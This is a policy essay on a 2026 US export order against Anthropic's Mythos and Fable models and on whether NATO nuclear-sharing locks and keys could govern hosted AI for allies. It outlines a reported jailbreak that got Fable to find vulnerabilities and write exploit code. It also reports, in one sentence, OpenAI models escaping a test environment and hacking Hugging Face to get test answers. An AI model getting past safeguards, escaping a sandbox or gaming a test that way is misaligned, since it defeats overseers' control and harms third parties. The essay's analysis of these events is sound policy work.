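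Lutnick required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models. The requirement covered every destination and any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore applied, with no exception for allies, to a minister in Brussels, a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle and some of Anthropic's own staff.

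Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### The security dispute

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy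 professionals.

The government's worry was reasonable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards kept its users from having the same abilities. An official who had seen one way around the safeguards could not know how many others existed, or who had found them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which one or how.

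Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit them. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company thought that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models for flaws this small would halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

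More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic's case looks stronger on the technical question, although the company tested its own product and had a great deal of money at stake. The government has not published a competing analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers at that centre tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

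Although the case for this particular jailbreak is weak, the government may still have been right to act quickly on the first warning. It is harder to justify keeping the order in place for over two weeks after Anthropic's engineers had begun meeting officials almost daily.

### How access came back

The government relaxed the order in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable remained unavailable. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed them and that their foreign employees were included. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

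On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for joint research, and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

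Foreign cyber defenders waited longer than American ones for Mythos. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for more partners, including international ones. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to cover every foreign person in the world.

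Lutnick relied on two powers. Under the export regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for using the first power. But it found no precedent for using either power to require a licence for every country, whatever the intended use.

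The main legal question is what someone has to send abroad for a model to count as exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. With API access, though, they never leave the developer's servers.
- **The answers.** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter concerned the models and did not identify any forbidden answers.
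- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and it has the weakest legal support.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill raises the same doubt about the department's existing authority as the November rule on chips.

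The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse-engineering a computer program. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not treated as an export, even though an expert might reconstruct the original code from it. This exception covers only releases inside the United States, so the comparison helps the engineer in Seattle more than the minister in Brussels.

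Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, a bipartisan group of four House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which restored access but left the legal questions unresolved.

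### A weapon against allies, or a mistake?

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" and will use it. According to Semafor, the order united European leaders in calling for the continent to develop its own frontier models. The politicians had good evidence for their view. The order treated Britain and China alike, even though British officials had helped to test the model. Washington issued it without public warning, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos. Kessler later said that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

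*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the fears are overblown, because the administration reacted hastily to a suspected jailbreak with the only tool it had, and because it has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies. Reiners accepts that personal animosity towards Anthropic may have played a part, but that too would have little to do with Europe. An article in War on the Rocks similarly blames the lack of a trusted process for checking claims of a jailbreak.

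The events of June fit this explanation better. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, which would have affected Americans too. There is no sign that they demanded anything from an allied government in return for restoring access. Kessler also testified that the letter did not go through the interagency review used for export licences. Without that review, the State Department, which deals with allies, had no required role in the decision to cut them off.

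That should not reassure allies much. If a hospital in Rotterdam loses a model it relies on, the damage is the same whether Washington meant to pressure the Dutch government or overlooked the hospital. A mistake may be harder to prevent, because an ally can't negotiate an end to a dispute it has no part in.

The June order also harmed the United States unusually badly, since Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. An order against customers in one country would be easier to carry out, because a developer usually knows where a business customer is based. The harm to American users was a restraint in June, but it would be much weaker in a dispute with a single ally.

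### What allies asked for

A few days after the shutdown, G7 leaders meeting at Evian in France discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners, according to three diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

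If a country is a trusted partner, its government might choose which hospitals and power companies get the model, but if only companies qualify, Washington could approve a French bank and refuse the French cybersecurity agency. Lutnick's letter of 26 June applied the phrase "trusted partners" to a list of particular organisations. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit.

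The European Union sought guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models through Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. France held up the EU's membership until it received informal guarantees that Europe would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU joined in late June 2026. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. Guaranteed access was his main request, but according to Reiners, he returned without even an informal promise.

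The guarantee France obtained protected Europe from having to restrict its own exports but gave it no claim on American exports. Europe had some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need, but Europe signed before getting anything on access in return.

On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine Pax Silica partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the UAE (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). They agreed to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI depends on. They also agreed to set up working groups on security, supply chains and AI adoption (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Germany, Sweden,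 the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

None of the terms in these reports guarantees a signatory continued access to an American model. The State Department had described Pax Silica's purpose as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to apply pressure. Its officials were thinking of China more than the United States, but a European minister could apply the phrase to June's shutdown. In The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the State Department says that agreeing on what to protect lays foundations on which partners can "innovate, invest, and grow". An ally could not cite this statement of hope in a dispute over access.

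American officials have reasons not to guarantee allies access to every future model. The guarantee would cover models that nobody has tested yet, and one ally with poor security could let a rival gain access. Officials could still promise something narrower, such as 30 days' notice, except in an emergency, before withdrawing a model from an allied government. The emergency exception would be difficult to write, since officials regarded what happened in June as an emergency.

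Without a guarantee, some allies are looking for alternatives. The EU and Canada have considered working together to strengthen their bargaining position. Reiners also expects Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, to become more attractive because they are cheap to run and no foreign supplier can withdraw a downloaded copy.

### The unpublished rules for new models

The June order responded to models already on sale, but the administration has also become involved before release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before launch. Officials would help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

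A government can limit access to a model by asking its developer to restrict the release. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, OpenAI said that this kind of government vetting should not become the norm in the long run. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

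Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, but a White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' repost of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be narrowly accurate, because a developer that follows a request is not formally obeying an order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, the scheme is voluntary in name only. The group politically opposes the administration, but Kessler's remark about "tools" supports its argument, because the remark was a reply to a question about companies that might not volunteer.

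The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally negotiating for a hosted model therefore could not know whether the developer was free to agree. Host countries in NATO nuclear sharing had at least signed the stockpile agreements, although these did not guarantee release of the weapons.

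The most recent announcement, in December, concerned safety inside the companies. According to a White House statement relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), six American firms agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Better controls might prevent some future emergencies, but the reported commitments do not mention access for allies.

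### Would a hosted model have kept running?

If a German ministry had been running Fable 5 on machines in Frankfurt on 12 June, the American government would have had a stronger legal argument than it had against API access. Sending usable weights to Germany fits the ordinary meaning of "export" much better than answering a question sent from there. The Harvard essay doubts that ordinary use is an export but accepts that access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The order's ban on transfers within a country could also have stopped an American company in Frankfurt from handing the model to a German one.

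The letter's effect on a copy the ministry already held is less clear. Lutnick addressed it to Anthropic and wrote about exports and transfers, so the ministry could argue that its transfer was complete. Under the government's broader reading, letting a foreign person use the model was itself a release, and Anthropic would have had to prevent that use if it could. In practice, the outcome would have depended on how much the machines depended on Anthropic to run.

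| Arrangement | What Anthropic would have needed a licence to do | What the machines could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Answer foreign users | Nothing for the ministry, which has no copy |
| Site run by an American provider | Keep serving the ministry | Run, but only if the provider's staff defied the order |
| Local operator, with keys from the developer | Probably renew the keys or send an update | Run until the permission expired or the machines restarted |
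| Disconnected site | Send a new copy or an update | Keep running, if the software had no expiry date |

Only the disconnected site would clearly have protected the ministry from a sudden cut-off. But Fable was three days old when the order came, and updates reach such a site slowly, so the ministry would probably still have been using an older model there. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so the ministry could have kept using them through the API.

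A disconnected copy of Fable would also have made the original security problem worse. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for jailbreaks, and it could not do this at a site with no connection. Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, which it could install on its own servers for everyone. In Frankfurt the old safeguards would have stayed in place until the ministry installed the update, and anyone there who knew the jailbreak technique could have kept using it. An American official worried about jailbreaks would therefore have more reason to refuse a licence for a disconnected copy than for any other kind of hosted deployment.

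## Whether the nuclear pattern fits hosted AI

The locks used in nuclear sharing carry over to hosted AI fairly well, but most of the benefits of hosting for an ally do not, because they depend on a defence treaty and on a weapon that nobody expects to use.

### The parts compared

| Nuclear sharing | Hosted AI | Match | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault on the host's base | Protected machine in the host's data centre | Partial | Both keep a foreign asset on the host's soil, but the machine must decrypt the weights to do its job |
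| American custodians | Remote attestation, plus the provider's staff at some sites | Partial | Software can withhold a key, but seizing a machine is not an attack on American troops |
| Permissive action link code | Decryption key | Close | Without the leader's secret number, the host has a useless object |
| President's decision to release | Developer's renewal of the key, under American law | Partial | Two parties can refuse, and the permission has to keep coming |
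| Host's aircraft and pilots | Host's building, power and data | Partial | The host can withhold them, but the leader can run the model elsewhere |
| Stockpile agreement | Hosting contract | Partial | Both can settle custody and costs, but a company usually signs the contract |
| Nuclear Planning Group | Joint access council | Absent | No such body exists |
| North Atlantic Treaty | Guarantee of continued access | Absent | The United States has not given one |

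The code that unlocks a nuclear bomb and the key that unlocks a hosted model are a close match only until someone uses them. A hosted model is unlocked the whole time it is in service, whereas a bomb would be unlocked only in a nuclear war.

In a joint access council, the leading country's government, the developers and the hosts could discuss release dates, retirements, safeguards and the grounds for an emergency withdrawal. NATO would be an obvious place for it, but *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute over which allies could use the most cyber-capable models was confined to informal talks at the Ankara summit in July.

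A council modeled on the Nuclear Planning Group would be the easiest part of the nuclear pattern to copy, since it needs no new technology and leaves the weights where they are. Like that group, it would give allies influence over the rules, but it would not give them the power to keep a model running. It would also have to work faster. The Nuclear Planning Group was 13 years old when NATO made its 1979 missile decision, and several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in two years.

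### A locked model reassures nobody

A bomb can sit in a vault for decades and still reassure an ally, as long as the ally believes the president might use it. An AI model is useful only while it is unlocked, because a user such as a health ministry benefits from the answers it gets each day. The leader's permission therefore has to last for as long as the ministry uses the model.

A bomb stays locked until someone deliberately decides to release it, whereas a hosted model is normally running. If the model needs regular keys to keep running, a missed message or a lapsed contract could shut it down without anyone deciding to.

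Withdrawing a model is also a much more usable threat than withdrawing nuclear protection. An ally notices almost immediately when it loses a model, but nothing at Kleine Brogel would change if a president privately decided never to use a nuclear weapon to defend Belgium. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts how Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, on 2 June 2026, and how the American order shut them out ten days later.

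The leader loses money from foreign customers when it withdraws a model. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. That is a good reason to avoid another worldwide ban, but not to avoid a ban on one small country.

### Copying and ageing

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so each additional AI host puts the entire model at risk again, whereas an additional nuclear host puts only a few more bombs at risk. *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model*, a summary of a Foreign Affairs article by the Romanian news site Digi24, makes the same contrast between nuclear materials, which inspectors can track, and models, which people can copy and adapt.

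One response, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to confine model weights to perhaps a handful of data centres, with security that another party can check. The paper also warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. A country that followed this advice would turn down most allies that wanted to host its models.

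Theft matters less as a model ages. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power. A leader could therefore share old weights much more freely than new ones.

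But because models age, the leader can also reduce a host's access more quietly, by leaving the current version running and withholding the next one. The Economist's article gives the example of an attacker with version 5 of a model and a defender with version 4. If version 5 finds just one more vulnerability, the attacker gets in. The article predicts that the United States will keep the best models for itself and give allies the next best, as it did when it kept the F-22 fighter and sold them the F-35.

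Even Britain has had to wait to test the newest American models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the American government test them before Britain's AI Security Institute received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report from September 2026. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1.

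### The host's data and the company's model

A hosted model's operator might be able to read a ministry's requests, which could reveal the ministry's negotiating position or its weakest computer systems. The American squadron at a Belgian base can guard a bomb without reading Belgian government documents. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Farrell and Newman between a central state's power to cut others off from a network and its power to watch what passes through it. Nuclear sharing gives the United States mainly the first power, but a hosted model could give it both. Protected execution can hide the requests, but the leading state would still learn something from any monitoring for misuse.

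Ownership is also different. The US government owns its bombs, and only the president can order their use. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares this authority to the power of AI company heads, who can decide almost by themselves to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. An ally hosting a model would need promises from both the American government, which can order a withdrawal, and the company, which can go bankrupt, be sold or retire the model.

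These two guarantors may also come into conflict. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the US government's blacklisting of Anthropic as part of a wider effort to show that it can reclaim control of American frontier AI. The weapons covered by a stockpile agreement had no private owner who could quarrel with Washington. A hosting agreement could reduce the danger by combining a fixed-term export licence with a contract that made the company pay for early withdrawal, though neither would bind a government that declared an emergency.

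### Keys that last 1, 7 or 30 days

Suppose a developer sends a hosted system a new key every day, much like the periodically renewed licences that CNAS (2024) describes for AI chips. Each key works for a fixed number of days, and the system shuts down when its latest key expires. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the leader stops sending keys for 18 days, about as long as the June suspension lasted. In a separate case, the host seizes the system and the developer permanently stops sending keys. In both cases, the last key arrived just before the suspension or seizure.

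| Each key is valid for | Service during an 18-day cut-off | Days without service | How long the host can run a seized system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 17 | 1 day |
| 7 days | 7 days | 11 | 7 days |
| 30 days | All 18 days, with 12 to spare | 0 | 30 days |

In general, service lasts as long as the key is valid or the cut-off continues, whichever is shorter. A seized system runs until its key expires. If the trouble starts just before the next renewal, the host has up to a day less.

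If keys stay valid for longer, an honest host can run the system for longer after the leader withdraws, but so can a host that has seized it, because in both cases the machines stop receiving new keys. No validity period can fully satisfy both the leader, which wants the system to stop quickly after a seizure, and the host, which wants it to keep running after a withdrawal.

The difference between one day and 30 could matter. At 100 requests per second, a seized system would answer 8.64 million requests in a day and about 259 million in 30 days. The host could use those answers to look for software flaws or train a model of its own.

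The two sides could soften this tradeoff by using keys that last longer for older models. The newest model might have one-day keys and its predecessor 30-day keys. In an 18-day cut-off, the host would then fall back to the older model after a day instead of losing everything. After a seizure, the host would have a month with the older model, which would worry the leader less than the newest one.

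A working key also doesn't give the operator permission to use it. If an American company runs the site, a legal ban could require it to stop on the first day, even with 29 days left on the key. A local operator might be freer to continue, but it could hesitate if it needed American chips later.

The system may need other foreign services besides the key. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI across many sites, warns that a local model is less sovereign if it depends on foreign logins, key storage, usage reporting or management software. It recommends listing all these dependencies. A host that negotiated a 30-day key but overlooked a foreign login service could still lose access to the model within hours if that service were cut off.

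### Withdrawal, seizure, disagreement and war

If the leader withdraws the model, the host is worse off than Turkey was when it lost its Jupiter missiles. American submarines took over the missiles' role, but the host has only the replacement it has prepared. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them, at an estimated cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

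That replacement might be good enough for sorting security logs, but it would be worse at harder work. In July 2026, British and American government testers reported on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

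Seizing a hosted system would be politically easier than seizing a bomb, because police with a court order might meet only local technicians. But a government that wanted to remain an ally would gain little from seizing a model that soon stopped working. A host that is leaving the alliance anyway and has a laboratory capable of extracting the weights is more dangerous, because an expiring key might not prevent the extraction.

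The leader and host could also disagree about a use. Suppose the host's cyber agency wants the model to attack a replica of the national power grid to find the grid's weak points, and the model's safeguards block the request. The agency knows the target is a replica, but the request looks to the developer like preparation for sabotage. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes the general problem that the provider knows the model best but lacks the full context of each use.

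NATO's consultation procedures would be far too slow for hosted AI. They concern a decision that the allies hope never to make, while a busy agency might send a model thousands of disputed requests a day. The two sides would have to agree in advance on which types of use are allowed and name officials who could approve exceptions.

The leader might also want to use the hosted machines for something the host opposes, such as planning airstrikes. The host could cut the power, but the leader could run the same model in Virginia. In nuclear sharing, a host's veto over its own aircraft has the same weakness.

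War could cut the link even if nobody wanted to withdraw the model. Wiesner's answer for bombs was that the code could be sent wherever the order to attack could. That doesn't help a host whose hospitals need the model when no messages are getting through. The leader could issue keys that lasted longer as a crisis worsened, but an enemy army would then be more likely to capture a site whose key still worked. Staff could erase the key before the site was captured, which is much easier than destroying a warhead.

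### What a second key would protect

Britain's key for the Thor missile prevented an American launch without British consent. A key for an AI system could let the host country block other acts, such as installing a new model version without its consent, sending data abroad or using the machines for someone else's military operation. The host can already stop these acts by cutting the power, but that would also stop its hospitals from using the model. A key could block one update and leave the rest of the service running.

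Safety is another reason for a second key. As the Modern War Institute points out, guarding a bomb is mostly about controlling people, but AI safety also involves controlling a system that may outwit its developers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to the test they were taking. After that incident, a host country might well want a way to stop a model on its territory without first contacting the developer.

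The second key would not protect the host from a withdrawal. If the system needs both keys, the leader can still stop it by refusing. The host would need a different rule that sometimes let it proceed without the leader.

| Rule | Can the host continue if the leader refuses? | Can the leader stop a seized system? |
|---|---|---|
| Both keys required | No | Yes |
| Either key is enough | Yes | No |
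| Any two of three keys, with an agreed outsider holding the third | Only with the outsider's help | Yes, unless the outsider helps the host |

If either key alone is enough, the host has nearly everything it would get from a weight transfer. The two-of-three rule is more promising, because the outsider holding the third key can find out why the leader has refused. The outsider could then help the host if the leader had withdrawn without good reason, and refuse if the host had sent in its army.

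A joint access council, or an ally that both sides trusted, might hold the third key. The American government would have to accept in advance that others could sometimes overrule it, which it has never done for nuclear weapons. The third keyholder would also need protection from American pressure, which few allies could promise.

### Locks on chips

Some policy proposals would put locks on the chips instead of the model. CNAS's licences would tie a chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes security hardware for AI chips, with an unexpired licence as a condition for computations of a certain size. It also considers requiring encryption for any weights that leave the chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a processor on the chip that would need continuing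 signed approval, without which the chip would slow down or stop.

A chip lock would stop a host that seized the data centre from using its chips for other models, which a lock on the weights cannot do. But it goes much further than a permissive action link, which locks the bomb but still lets Belgium fly the aircraft that would carry it. A chip lock is more like a lock on the aircraft, because the leader could also use it to stop the host's own models, including any open model the host had kept in case of a withdrawal.

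The lock would also be a target, because an attacker who stole the signing key might be able to shut down every chip that relied on it. Separate keys for each site would limit the damage but require more administration, as with separate codes for bombs.

Officials would also need to decide when to use such a switch. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for AI "kill switches" leave unclear who would act, what would shut down and what would justify it. These questions are easier to answer for a bomb, because each lock affects one weapon and stays closed unless the president authorises its use. An AI switch, by contrast, could affect thousands of users who had done nothing wrong.

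### A non-proliferation treaty for AI

Belfield's version of a non-proliferation treaty for AI is a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the safety and security standards of a new International AI Agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows nuclear exports only to states that accept international safeguards.

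Belfield argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a state cannot stockpile enough of them to stay competitive for long. The proposed system would start with a register of chips and then add audits and locks. Belfield accepts that it would encourage smuggling, increase tension with China and divide states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not.

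AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises three objections. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no input that governments can reliably deny to others, and its strategic effect grows gradually. The second objection contradicts Belfield. Belfield's argument looks stronger for the largest training runs, which still need enormous numbers of chips from a few suppliers. It looks weaker for older capabilities, because any fixed limit on computing power will let through better models each year. Belfield also says that advances in algorithms or in training across many sites would weaken the argument.

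The politics may be harder than the engineering. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. The Soviet Union had rejected the earlier Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could easily say the same of a treaty that allowed American models in allied countries while denying China the chips to compete.

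Members would also need to check that others were complying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although an earlier system repeatedly missed secret facilities. Baker thinks inspectors could manage the main difficulties of checking large AI training runs, given substantial preparation. A hosting agreement would be harder to check because inspectors would also have to make sure nobody was running a copy of the finished model elsewhere.

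### Is hosting a transfer of control?

A treaty on the spread of frontier models would need to answer this question: *Does a state transfer control of a model if the model runs in another state, for that state's use, while the first state or a company under its law keeps the keys?*

American lawyers argued in 1967 that stationing nuclear weapons abroad involved no transfer until a decision to go to war. That argument doesn't work for hosted AI models, which have no equivalent moment because the host's officials use them from the first day. Whether hosting counts as a transfer therefore depends on what "control" means.

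| Control means that the host can... | API access | Hosted, with expiring keys | Hosted and disconnected | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| keep using it against the leader's wishes | No | Until the key expires | Yes, if it has no expiry date | Yes |
| copy or alter the weights | No | No, if the protections hold | No, if the protections hold | Yes |

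Under the broadest definition of control, every foreign customer would have it, which would make the treaty unworkable. Under the narrowest, a state could run a disconnected frontier model for years without anyone's permission and still claim that it had received nothing. The best test seems to be whether a state can keep using the model against the leader's wishes, because a state that can do this has the capability in any sense that would worry its neighbours.

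Under this test, whether a system complied with the treaty would depend on how long its keys stay valid. If the limit were seven days, a system with one-day keys would be lawful, while one with 30-day keys would count as a transfer. The negotiators should state the limit in the treaty text so that every government can read it before signing. Many governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the United States had published its interpretation.

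### Building models together

Allies might prefer to own part of a model instead of hosting someone else's. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies, based on the F-35 fighter programme. In that programme, a country's tier reflects how much it contributes, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. The AI partners would share the costs, but the computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security.

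The United States would probably make the decisions too. Belfield expects allies to get notice and consultation but no vote, because voting could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. They could object or withdraw. This is roughly the role they have in the Nuclear Planning Group, except that they would also help pay for the system. Under the Multilateral Force, too, allies would have paid for a system they didn't control, but hosted AI would give them a product to use in peacetime.

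Belfield thinks involving several governments would make the project safer and less alarming to rivals, because a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret. Belfield ranks it above a private or purely national project on five of seven criteria, but last on feasibility. Allies would have some bargaining power through Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and plentiful electricity in countries such as Canada and France. But Belfield wrote in 2024, before the June suspension, and an ally might now want more than a promise of consultation.

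The alternative is a project without the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the same case for Sweden. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how it trained and tested them, which a customer or host does not get.

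The main obstacle is computing power. The Oxford report puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational capacity at about a tenth of America's. Newer methods let data centres in several countries train one model together, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. The partnership's first models would therefore probably lag behind American models.

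The members would also have to decide where to keep the weights and who could stop the model. Giving each member a full copy would protect them all from being cut off, but it would multiply the risk of theft. Keeping the only copy in France would make France the new leader.

Some allies may accept these problems anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, and Russia and China built their own systems, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars. A hosting agreement that let the leader withdraw at any time would give allies a similar reason to build their own models.

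### Hosting for a rival

Under NATO nuclear sharing, Belgium could accept bombs it did not control because the United States had promised in a defence pact to help defend it. The United States had no such pact with the Soviet Union and never offered to share bombs with it. A hosted model that an opponent can stop has a similar problem.

A rival's companies could use such a model to write software, and its hospitals could use it to sort records. But the rival could not safely depend on it for its armed forces, its power grid or anything else that its opponent might want to disrupt. The rival's best reason for wanting the machines at home might be to take them apart, since API access would provide most of the commercial benefit without putting the weights in a building that a hostile intelligence service could enter.

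The leading country may still want a rival to have certain safety tools. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States shared the basic designs of early permissive action links, which are locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, and that these were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The United States kept no control over the Soviet locks. If it wanted China to have a model that prevented accidents, it would likewise have little reason to keep the ability to turn that model off.

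An AI chip's security technology is harder to share than a simple lock. Hatz describes Ding's finding that more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Fully explaining how a chip protects a model's weights might help a rival break the protection. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for verifying agreements and shared technical protocols may be better suited to cooperation, though jointly built systems could still contain hidden backdoors.

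Many potential hosts are neither rivals nor treaty allies, the United Arab Emirates being the clearest example. Without a pact like NATO's, its bargain with the United States over Chinese technology lasts only as long as both sides find it worthwhile. If the UAE wanted to buy Chinese equipment again, the United States could threaten to withhold the keys, and the UAE could threaten to cut power to the data centers.
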